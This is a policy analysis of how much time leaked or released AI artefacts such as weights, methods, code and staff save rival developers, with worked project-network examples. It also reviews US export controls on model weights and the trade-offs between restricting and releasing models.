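*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) uses the same method to look for delays instead of savings. It starts from a model of a weapons project that Harney and colleagues published in 2006. In the 2009 version, a fictional country wants to finish a first small batch of weapons as soon as possible, and an outside power with limited money and diplomatic goodwill tries to delay it. The outside power acts first, and the country sees what it has done and rearranges the work to lose as little time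 as possible. Software searches for the set of delays that holds up the project longest after the country has adapted.

The country can adapt in two ways, and both matter for AI. First, it can put more people or money into a task to finish it sooner, within a budget and down to some minimum time. Similarly, a developer that obtains training code might move its software engineers to other work, so the code could speed up unrelated tasks. Second, the country can switch to another technology that reaches the same milestone. T(without) should therefore be the time the recipient would need by its fastest remaining route, which may not be its current one.

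Delaying a non-critical task can hold up a project more than delaying a critical one, though according to Brown and colleagues, military planners usually assume that they should target the critical tasks they can delay longest. In a small example, five critical tasks take four weeks each, and the outside power can delay any one of them by two weeks. A longer task runs alongside them with two weeks of slack, and the outside power can delay it by six. Delaying the longer task holds up the project by four weeks, twice as much as delaying any one of the critical tasks.

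Speeding up a task that has slack does not by itself shorten the project, however large the speed-up, and speeding up a critical task helps only until another chain of tasks becomes the longest. *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon* (Skroch, 2004), an earlier thesis by one of the same researchers, considers the builder's perspective and shows how expediting critical tasks could finish a project sooner.

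### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model as capable as a leading closed one and has to build it from scratch. All the durations in this example are invented.

| Task | Months | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain compute | 12 | At once |
| Work out the methods | 9 | At once |
| Write the training software | 6 | At once |
| Prepare the data | 5 | At once |
| Train the base model | 8 | After all four tasks above |
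| Post-training | 5 | After training |
| Adapt the model to its purpose | 2 | After post-training |

The company can prepare everything in parallel, so only the slowest of the first four tasks counts:

> total time = max(12, 9, 6, 5) + 8 + 5 + 2 = 27 months

For the last three months before training, it has its methods, software and data ready and is just waiting for chips.

Suppose a rival has the same staff and plans but can get its compute in two months. Its preparation still takes nine months, because it has to work out the methods, so the total is 24 months. Getting the chips ten months sooner brings its model forward by only three months.

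Different artefacts then save the two companies different amounts of time.

| Artefact | What it changes | Months saved, compute in 12 months | Months saved, compute in 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the methods | Methods take 2 months | 0 | 3 |
| Training code and logs | Software takes 1, training 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning traces from a stronger model | Post-training takes 2 | 3 | 3 |
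| Experienced staff | Methods take 3, software 2, training 4, post-training 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Weights | 1 month to get hardware to run the model, then 2 to adapt it | 24 | 21 |

The description cuts seven months of research. The company that is short of chips saves no time, because it would have finished the research before its chips arrived anyway. Its rival saves three months, because after that it would still be waiting for the software to be finished. Officials who want to know whether publishing a method would help a competitor may learn more from the competitor's chip deliveries than from the paper.

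Some artefacts save more time together than the sum of what they save separately. If the rival gets both the description and the code, its preparation takes five months (the time it needs for the data), its training takes six, and its total falls to 18 months. That saves six months, one more than the combined five months (three and two) that the artefacts save separately. Faster software doesn't shorten preparation while the methods take nine months, but it does once the rival has the methods, because the software then takes the longest. A developer that assesses each release by itself would miss the extra month.

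The savings from other combinations overlap. Experienced staff alone save the rival ten months and traces alone save it three, but both shorten post-training. If post-training takes two months with both, the two together save 11 months rather than 13.

The weights rank first in both columns because the assumed goal is to have a working model. If the goal is instead to train a better successor, the recipient still needs the compute, the methods and a training run of its own. It can use the old model as a teacher, so suppose the weights shorten post-training as much as the traces do. The weights then save three months in both columns, while staff still save six or ten months and rank first.

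The 24-month saving also depends on the company having no quicker way to get such a model. If an equally good open-weight model were due in six months, the company could get its hardware in the meantime and finish adapting the model two months after its release. Stolen weights would then save it five months instead of 24, and none of the other artefacts would save it any time.

### Uncertain durations and failed projects

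The zero in the table looks more certain than it is, because nobody knows in advance exactly how long a delivery or a research project will take. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* treats the length of a weapons project as uncertain and compares plans that the outside power fixes in advance with plans that it can change along the way.

An artefact that would save no time if every delay were average can still save some time on average when the delays are uncertain. Suppose that the chips in the example take 8, 12 or 16 months and the methods take 6, 9 or 12, with each possibility equally likely and the two delays unrelated. The average delays are the same as before. A description of the methods saves nothing in seven of the nine combinations. But if the chips take 8 months, it saves one month when the methods would have taken 9 and four months when they would have taken 12. The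 average saving across all nine combinations is a little over half a month.

The project also gets longer, from 27 months to an average of about 27.6. In this example, a late delivery always delays training, but an early one may not save as much time because the company may still have to wait for its methods. Estimates that use only the average length of each task therefore tend to predict too early a finish, for an adversary's project as well as one's own.

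Failure is harder to include, because the method assumes that every task eventually gets done. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of ever getting a large training run to work with its own people, and an 80% chance with experienced staff. The six months in the table apply only to the cases where it would have succeeded anyway. Half the time, the experienced staff turn a failure into a success, which could easily matter more than the six months.

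A simple network also represents each task as done once, in order, but AI developers often have to return to earlier tasks. If a training run goes wrong, they may have to fix the data or rewrite the software. An artefact that prevents one such failure could save more time than its effect on any single task suggests. Training logs may be useful mainly for this reason.

The durations have to reflect the recipient's absorptive capacity, which is easy to leave out. An analyst who writes "software takes 1 month" has assumed that the recipient's engineers can understand somebody else's code and get it running on different chips. Cottier's estimates for EleutherAI and Meta differed about fourfold for the same code, so each recipient needs its own network. Brown and colleagues had a database with thousands of details about their project, including the country's ability to assemble people and resources.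 For AI, companies hold much of the equivalent information and don't publish it.

### Turning efficiency into months

A quicker approach is to skip the individual tasks and estimate how much compute an artefact is worth, which researchers call its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with a new method on 100 units of compute matches one trained the old way on 300, the gain is threefold.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains how to estimate such gains from published results, for improvements that developers add after the main training run. The method is to find a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it. If the larger model took five times as much compute to train, the improvement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute. The true gain could be higher, because the smaller model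 did better than the larger one, not just as well. The two models should otherwise be as similar as possible, or the estimate will include the effects of other differences between them.

To convert the gain into time, researchers need to know how fast "effective compute" is growing. This is the physical compute a developer uses, multiplied by improvements in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that in image recognition, better algorithms alone doubled effective compute about every nine months.

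Suppose effective compute grows *g*-fold a year. After *t* years it is *g* to the power *t* times as large. An artefact with a *k*-fold gain gives the recipient at once what it would otherwise have reached when that growth equalled *k*:

> gᵗ = k, so time saved in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that, for the leading language models, yearly growth is about threefold from algorithms and about fivefold from training compute. They describe the combined rate as more than tenfold, and multiplying the two gives fifteenfold. The time saved by a threefold gain depends heavily on which of these rates is used.

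| What is growing | Growth per year (g) | Months saved by a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency only | 3 | 12 |
| Training compute only | 5 | 8.2 |
| Both, rounded down | 10 | 5.7 |
| Both, multiplied out | 15 | 4.9 |

A recipient that is improving quickly saves the least time, because it would soon have made up the difference anyway. If a recipient can't get more chips and isn't learning better methods, *g* is 1 and the formula gives no finite answer, as with the small group that could never have trained a model by itself.

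When gains in compute multiply, the time they save adds up, so a ninefold gain saves only twice as much time as a threefold one. The gain in performance can also be modest. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. At that rate, three times as much compute would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 59%.

### Why the conversion can mislead

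The estimate is only as accurate as *k* and *g*, and both are uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a test of difficult mathematics, the gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. At tenfold yearly growth, the formula gives 19 months for the first figure and 27 for the second, so changing only the test adds eight months to the estimate.

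The formula can also give misleading answers about company secrets. It would convert Microsoft's 60-fold advantage over small developers into 21 months saved, and DeepSeek's 2.3-fold advantage into about four. This doesn't mean Microsoft's methods would help a rival five times as much as DeepSeek's, since Microsoft's figure may owe a lot to artificial training data.

Another problem is that some methods help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues note that the measured gain from such a method can seem to grow over the years simply because developers are training bigger models. An analyst who measures *k* on a large model and applies it to a recipient training small models will therefore overestimate how many months the recipient saves.

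*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks *g* directly by looking for models that match earlier ones with less compute. The yearly improvements range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The researchers call this method quite unreliable because they have so little data. A threefold gain would save 19 months at the twofold rate and about two months at the 400-fold rate.

The industry's average growth rate may also be wrong for a particular recipient. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes for simplicity that better hardware and methods reach every developer, but acknowledges that leading companies may keep some of them private. Progress could then slow substantially for developers with small budgets, which would make leaks more valuable. If a rival had only fivefold growth in compute and no new methods from outside, a threefold gain would save it 8.2 months instead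 of 5.7.

The formula doesn't account for skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes a similar simplification and notes that a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because large-scale training is difficult engineering. The formula assumes that the recipient can immediately apply the improved method as well as its inventors did. It also treats compute as the only bottleneck, so it is of little use for estimating the time saved by an engineer who prevents failed runs, or by weights that let the recipient skip training.

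It works better as an input to a project network. In the worked example, the description of the methods saved nothing for the company that was short of chips. But suppose the new method is also three times as efficient, so the company needs only a third as many chips. If they arrive at a steady rate, it has enough after four months. The software then takes longest to prepare, at six months, so the whole project takes 21 months and the description saves six. DeepSeek's efficient methods suggest that this is a realistic possibility, so analysts shouldn't assume that a shortage of chips makes a paper harmless.

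### Asking experts and writing scenarios

When there is too little data for a calculation, researchers can ask people with relevant experience for estimates. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 are a good model because each one names an artefact and a recipient and gives a range, so a reader who disagrees can see what to dispute. But experts can be badly wrong about how people will perform. In the biology trial, the specialists and experienced forecasters expected many more novices to complete the core tasks than actually did.

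Forecasts of theft are more speculative. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future month by month, in which a fictional American company leads a Chinese rival by about six months. Stealing the company's model in early 2026 would make China's research nearly 50% faster. China instead waits and steals a stronger model in February 2027. By August it is only two months behind, but it advances at half the American company's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Russia also regularly steals methods in the scenario, but gains little because it has no major AI project of its own.

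The direction of these effects is plausible and fits the evidence about absorptive capacity, but their sizes need more careful interpretation. "50% faster" refers only to progress in algorithms, which is assumed to be about half of all AI progress in the scenario. Overall progress would then be about 25% faster, so six months with the stolen model would put China roughly a month and a half ahead of where it would have been without it.

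The fall from six months to two is also less impressive than it looks, because AI is speeding up the American company's own research. By the summer of 2027, the company is making algorithmic progress at 10 to 25 times the normal rate, so a two-month lag represents 20 to 50 months of ordinary research. Six months at the 1.5-fold pace of early 2026 represents only nine. Months are therefore a poor unit of comparison when the speed of research changes this much, since China has more research to catch up on even though its lag is shorter.

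Comparing the two endings of *AI 2027* doesn't show what the theft achieved either, because they split after the theft and China gets the model in both. Chinese spies also pass on methods and designs throughout, which would have helped with or without the weights.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by a co-author of the scenario, explains the reasoning about security. It treats the theft of weights and the theft of methods separately, and bases some of its judgements on polls at two security workshops. In one poll, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030. The other poll had ten respondents.

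These are small groups of people who had chosen to attend events about AI security, and they may have been more worried than other experts. Dean also adjusted some of their answers to fit the scenario. For example, the ten respondents gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a theft of weights within a month, and he assumed it would. He is open about this and invites readers to disagree with his numbers. The larger limitation for a ranking is that the published questions cover whether theft will happen and how well companies can prevent it, but not how much time a thief would save.

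The scenario's forecast that China would be about six months behind in the middle of 2026 has held up fairly well. That July, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was also about six months behind. But CAISI compared released models, while Dean meant the lag behind models that American companies were still using internally, so the gap by his definition was probably larger.

The effect of theft remains untested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no known case of a model's weights being stolen that was confirmed and publicly documented. Open releases and moves by well-known researchers happen in public, so forecasters could practise on those by writing down in advance how soon a named developer will reach a certain test score, both with the artefact and without it. They could check the estimate with the artefact against what happened, but the estimate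 without it would still have to come from a model or from similar developers that didn't get the artefact.

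## Which artefacts do laws and company policies restrict now?

Officials apply US export law using a list of controlled products, software and technology, and they don't need to estimate how many months an artefact would save its recipient. Technology belongs with a controlled product if it is "required" for making that product, which is a narrower test than whether it would help.

### The "required" test

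The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main American export rules. BIS treats technology as "required" only if that technology is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance level at which a product is controlled. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and other exporting countries coordinate their control lists, uses the same basic test.

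BIS explains the test with an example. Suppose the rules control a product only if it runs at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer using technologies A, B and C can make the product run at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises that to 400. D and E are therefore "required", but A, B and C are not, although the manufacturer uses all five.

Like Bucy's idea of keystone equipment, the test covers whatever completes the set. That is a fair guide to time saved if the recipient already makes the 399 MHz version. But if a company starting from nothing needed five years to work out A, B and C and only one more for D and E, then A, B and C would save it far more time, yet they would fail the test. BIS can separately require a licence because of the destination, the recipient or the intended use, but the test itself does not depend on what the recipient already knows.

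How much a technology helps doesn't matter either. The entry for some military aircraft specifies only that the aircraft is for military use, with no speed or other performance level. Any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft therefore qualifies, "regardless of significance".

If applied to AI, the test would probably not cover the most widely useful methods. The transformer improves small models as well as large ones, so it would be hard to call it peculiarly responsible for models above some threshold. A technique that helps only at very large scale would be more likely to meet the test.

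The law covers some of what experienced staff know. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency, reproduces the legal definition of technology, which includes "written or oral communications" as well as blueprints and designs. An engineer who explains a controlled process over the phone to someone abroad may therefore be exporting it. But the definition covers information, and engineers who change jobs also take skills that nobody can put into words, which are hard to describe as information.

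American prosecutors can also use laws other than export controls. They won convictions against Linwei Ding for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, offences that don't depend on whether the export list covered Google's files. But trade-secret law protects information only while its owner keeps it secret, so it doesn't stop anyone from using a published method.

### What publication changes

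With a few exceptions, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also exempts unclassified technology or software from export rules once someone has made it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. Posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. A researcher can send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer, provided the aim is to make it public if the journal accepts it.

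A related exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If a company decides to keep such a result to itself, the result falls under the rules again. Much of what the rules cover needs no licence, but the company would need one to send the result to certain countries if it matched an entry on the list.

If the list covered a training technique, a developer might need a licence to email it to one engineer in Beijing but could post the same document publicly online without one. OpenAI published the GPT-3 papers openly online, and Cottier roughly estimates that they saved its strongest rivals about six months.

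The exceptions show that the government can still control published material when it wants to. BIS controls some encryption software even after publication. The rules cover such source code in electronic form but not in a printed book. They also cover files posted online for making certain firearms, if the files are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer.

In both cases the line falls roughly between text that people read and files that machines can use. Model weights belong with the files, since a recipient can run them without understanding them. A government that decided to control open weights would therefore have a precedent, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies.

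### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS took the opposite course with open weights in its first control on AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations).

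BIS said in the rule that it picked weights because basic architectures and supporting code were often already public. Where they weren't, it argued, reverse engineering them might be much easier than training new weights. That reasoning fits the evidence for recipients who want to use a model, because having the weights lets them skip the expensive training run. For recipients who want to build models, BIS relied on restricting chips. Cottier also judged access to chips to be the biggest barrier for developers trying to match GPT-3. The new entry did not cover methods.

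The control on weights applied worldwide. Officials would presume denial of every application to export such weights, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS justified the worldwide reach on the grounds that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so even an export to an ally carried some risk.

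However, companies from the US and certain allied countries could store controlled weights in most of the world without a licence if the facility met security standards, according to the regulatory text that the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule also extended the control to weights that foreign developers produced with advanced chips subject to US rules. Cloud companies were warned that they could become accomplices to an illegal export if they rented out computers to train such a model for a customer from outside the favoured countries.

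Open-weight models of any size were exempt. BIS said this was consistent with its general practice and cited a 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency. In that report, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models, collect evidence on their risks and benefits, and compare indicators against set thresholds before changing its approach.

A second, more unusual exemption depended on what people could already download. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. This comes close to writing marginal risk into law, because a stolen copy of a closed model saves little or no time for a recipient that can download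 something better.

A foreign developer could also have loosened American controls by releasing a strong open model. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months in 2026, so if officials had compared the models by ability, a closed model might have stayed restricted for about that long.

They may not have done so, because the rule measured models mainly by their training compute. Perkins Coie, another law firm, reports that BIS considered the number of operations a reasonable proxy for performance. A count of operations is easier to check than a test score, and a developer can't raise or lower it by training on the test questions. But it takes no account of better methods. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model after two years with an eighth of the compute:

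> 10²⁶ × 2^(−24/8) = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

The control wouldn't cover the new model, even though it would be just as capable as the old one. BIS could have adjusted the threshold, but it would have needed to track algorithmic progress, and estimates of that progress differ widely.

The proxy creates a similar gap for fine-tuned models. A company that privately trained an open model further needed a licence to export the result only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the total. Harmful changes can take far fewer operations. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the longest attempt to restore dangerous biological knowledge used 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly one two-millionth of the limit. A frontier model would need more than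 this small one, but probably still far less than the limit.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, argues that the exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. It adds that the threshold was about double the compute of the most advanced models of the time. But training compute for leading models was growing about fivefold a year, or doubling about every five months, so the control would soon have covered the newest closed models, which have no open substitute.

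The point about open weights is stronger, because a developer could avoid the control entirely by publishing its model's weights. This was an obvious option for a company that wanted its model widely used, though it would make no sense for one trying to sell access to its best model.

### A control that nobody enforces

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

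In May 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in the legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announced rescission, because the department had not finished removing it. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

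The department had tried to replace it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March. BIS had promised in its official agenda to rescind parts of the Diffusion rule and bring in something more streamlined. The blogger didn't know why BIS withdrew the final rule. In August, BIS's published definitions still referred readers to entry 4E091 for the meaning of "model weights".

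Most of what the government has issued since then concerns chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three documents that came out with the May 2025 announcement: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing chips from being diverted, and guidance on China's own advanced chips. In January 2026, BIS issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a final rule on how it reviews applications to export advanced computing hardware.

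The United States has a control on closed weights, which it doesn't enforce, and separate controls on the hardware for training and running models. Chip controls lengthen T(with) for nearly every artefact ranked here, because recipients need hardware to use weights, methods or code. They slow a recipient least when it already has enough chips or wants to run a small model on an ordinary computer.

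### Outputs and foreign open weights

The Diffusion rule deliberately did not restrict model outputs. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using the best models through apps and APIs, and saw controlling where the weights were stored as a way to allow that. This works if a model's answers don't help customers build a competing model. Distillation weakens that assumption, since a developer with chips and a good base model can train one on those answers.

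Developers therefore rely largely on their own contracts and defences. A contract does little to deter someone who has opened thousands of accounts under false names in another country. Public accusations, like those US agencies made in September 2026, don't stop a company from collecting more answers either.

US officials have also discussed measures that could limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal. More than 230 companies and organisations then signed an industry letter defending open weights. The essay's author firmly agrees with them.

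Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Regulation would then depend on what a model can do, whereas under the Diffusion rule it depended on training compute and whether the weights were public.

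Limiting American use of Chinese models would do nearly the opposite of what an export control does. Everyone outside the United States could still download the weights, so the limit would not slow a hostile recipient abroad. American companies, including those that use models to defend against hacking, would lose a cheap substitute for closed models. In AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's closed models did better than DeepSeek V4-Pro but cost far more per attempt, so a small security team might not be able to afford many attempts with them.

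### What developers protect

Closed-model developers have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights private, and weights are relatively easy to guard because a company can store the file in a few places and limit who can copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an algorithmic insight usually can't be isolated like that. RAND first published a framework for securing weights, and adapted it to insights only in July 2026.

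The newer framework has five security levels for insights, each meant to withstand a more capable adversary than the last. The first two mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The third adds a formal system for classifying insights and limiting who may know each one, as well as measures against insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on staff travel and remote work. Some of these measures might take years and need government support.

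Those measures would also slow the company's own research, because an engineer who can't ask another team how it solved a problem may have to solve it again. The RAND team leaves each company to decide which insights are important enough to justify this delay.

Companies have been more willing to hide a model's full reasoning traces. This is one of the few restrictions that closely match the evidence on how much time an artefact saves its recipient, but it doesn't affect developers who distil from open reasoning models, because they can generate the traces themselves.

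For models that are good at hacking, a developer can limit who gets access first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known early use of delay as a safeguard. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls a period of early access for chosen defenders, followed by public release, a "defender-first window". It gives them an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protections before two other events, the public release and the moment when attackers obtain an adequate substitute:

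> time to deploy < the shorter of (time until release, time until attackers have a substitute)

Suppose a developer gives defenders access to a model six months before its public release, but attackers can download an equally good model after four. Defenders who need five months to fix their systems will finish before the release, but a month after attackers can get the other model. A longer early-access period wouldn't help them, though faster repairs would. A small company that the developer doesn't choose as an early-access partner must wait for the public release or find another model.

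The table sets these restrictions beside the evidence on time saved.

| Artefact | Present restriction | Main gap relative to the evidence on time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Company security; a US export control that nobody enforces | The control is based on training compute, so it misses capable models trained efficiently |
| Open weights | Exempt from the US control on weights; some developers delay release or give partners early access | They save most time for people who could never train a model, and nobody can recall them |
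| Methods | Secrecy and trade-secret law; publication generally takes them outside export law | Probably worth more than weights to a developer with chips, but harder to protect |
| Training code | Secrecy and trade-secret law; published code is mostly exempt | The same code saves a small group much more time than a large company |
| Data | Mostly company secrecy; controls on hazardous biological data are still a proposal | New laboratory measurements may have no quick substitute |
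| Outputs | Contracts, account bans and hidden reasoning traces | Developers with good base models gain most, and some use false accounts or open models instead |
| Experienced staff | Trade-secret law, limits on who knows what, and export law for controlled information they disclose | Practical skill moves with the person and can save a builder more time than documents |

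## When should a high rank lead to restriction?

A company might work out that its senior engineers would save a rival more time than any file it owns. It couldn't do much about this, because engineers can resign. A restriction delays a recipient only if it stops the transfer, so the ranking needs a rough correction:

> expected delay = time saved × share of transfers the restriction prevents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiring experienced staff saves a rival ten months, and that a company can prevent one such hire in ten. Reasoning traces save the rival three months, but hiding them defeats eight in ten attempts to obtain them. Hiding the traces then delays rivals by 2.4 months on average, while trying to keep staff delays them by one month, even though staff rank much higher.

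Even a long delay is worth having only if the capability is dangerous, and somebody usually pays for it. Anyone deciding on a restriction therefore has to ask several other questions:

- How much harm could the recipient do with the capability?
- How soon could it get a substitute?
- Can the developer or a government contain the artefact?
- If releasing it turns out to be a mistake, can anyone undo the release?
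- What would the restriction cost researchers, competitors and people who defend against attacks?

### What an artefact adds to existing risks

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
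2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found gaps in six. They claim only that none of the six showed by itself that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong. The gaps help explain why the same arguments kept recurring. One side would show that an open model gave accurate information about a dangerous virus, and the other would reply that the same information was on the internet.

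Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could run similar tools on their own systems, which they know better than an outsider does. In February 2024 the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk to be low.

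The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open models let people with no special skill produce them, and users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. The team judged the marginal risk considerable. It thought that stopping the spread of general-purpose models was no longer feasible, but that cracking down on models tailored to making these images still was. The best artefacts to restrict were therefore these later, more specialised models rather than the original weights.

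The judgement about software flaws has not held up well. It depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attackers and defenders not shifting dramatically as models improved. An analyst repeating the procedure today would have to consider GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox, and would answer steps 4 and 5 differently.

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares an open release with. If the realistic alternative is API access, the analyst has to allow for the API's safeguards sometimes failing. If thousands of fraudulent accounts have already used a developer's hosted model, the developer can't assume that keeping the weights private keeps the capability from everyone it distrusts.

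Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or cover unforeseen dangers. The benefits they list include privacy, more competition and better science, though weights alone don't provide all of them. For example, researchers also need a model's training data to find out where its biases come from.

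### Attackers and defenders

An artefact can add to the risk and still help defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest how to judge which group gains more from publication. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

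Publishing a software flaw often does more good than harm by this test. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

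Shevlane and Dafoe thought the weaknesses AI exploits would often be hard to fix, like flaws in locks, rather than easy to patch, like flaws in software. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and it is hard to stop people from recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Models that attack software are a partial exception, because defenders can patch the flaws, though this only helps if the patches arrive in time.

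The same test helps identify which recipients matter. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs between artefacts. A deep insight helps strong developers who would not quite have found it themselves, code helps weaker ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Cottier later estimated that the same training code would have saved EleutherAI much more time than Meta, which fits this well.

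Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard an argument developers often make, that withholding is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Two master's students at Brown University made this point in 2019 by replicating GPT-2 and releasing their version. If five laboratories each publish because the other four will, all five publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. A researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" OpenAI's team had a similar worry about a series of releases that each add only a little.

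However, a single developer can't decide for the whole field. If a foreign competitor will release an equivalent model in four months regardless, withholding prevents at most four months of harm, while customers and researchers still go without the model. The rule makes more sense for a government, or for a group of companies that can make and keep an agreement. A developer acting alone would exaggerate how much its restraint achieves if it ignored likely substitutes.

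### Who waits longest for a substitute

Some people get substitutes much sooner than others, and Commey modelled the consequences mathematically. Suppose a developer withholds an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders such as small companies and volunteer software maintainers have fewer options. Commey assumes that substitutes arrive at a constant rate of 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 a year for the defenders, so the average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years.

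A rate of 0.95 a year doesn't mean a 95% chance of getting a substitute within a year. The chance is 1 − e^(−0.95), or about 61%, compared with about 50% for defenders. If the developer releases the model at once, the only people who are better off a year later are those who would still have been waiting:

> expected capability added by release = q × e^(−rate × time)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The table gives the results when the model is equally useful to every group. Opportunists are people with few resources who would misuse a model if it were easy to get. They are assumed to have no substitute for it.

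| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | *q* |

So release adds more to defenders than to the adversaries that officials worry about most, but the last column complicates the case for release. Suppose that each unit of capability does as much harm in an adversary's hands as it prevents in defenders' hands. After a year, release adds 0.50 units of protection and 0.39 units of harm, a net benefit of 0.11. But opportunists gain a full unit, and if they do even a ninth as much harm with it as the adversaries would, they cancel the benefit. This calculation also leaves out the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights.

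The model may also not be equally useful to adversaries and defenders. Commey's baseline sets its usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which brings the one-year figures closer together, at 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. If the model were more than about 1.28 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, release would help adversaries more than defenders at one year.

The two rates are also assumptions, and swapping which group is faster reverses the result. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82*q* to adversaries and 0.22*q* to defenders after a year. Commey also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, but one strong open-weight release could supply both on the same day. Even then, one group might be able to use it sooner. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which a state agency can obtain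 more easily than a volunteer.

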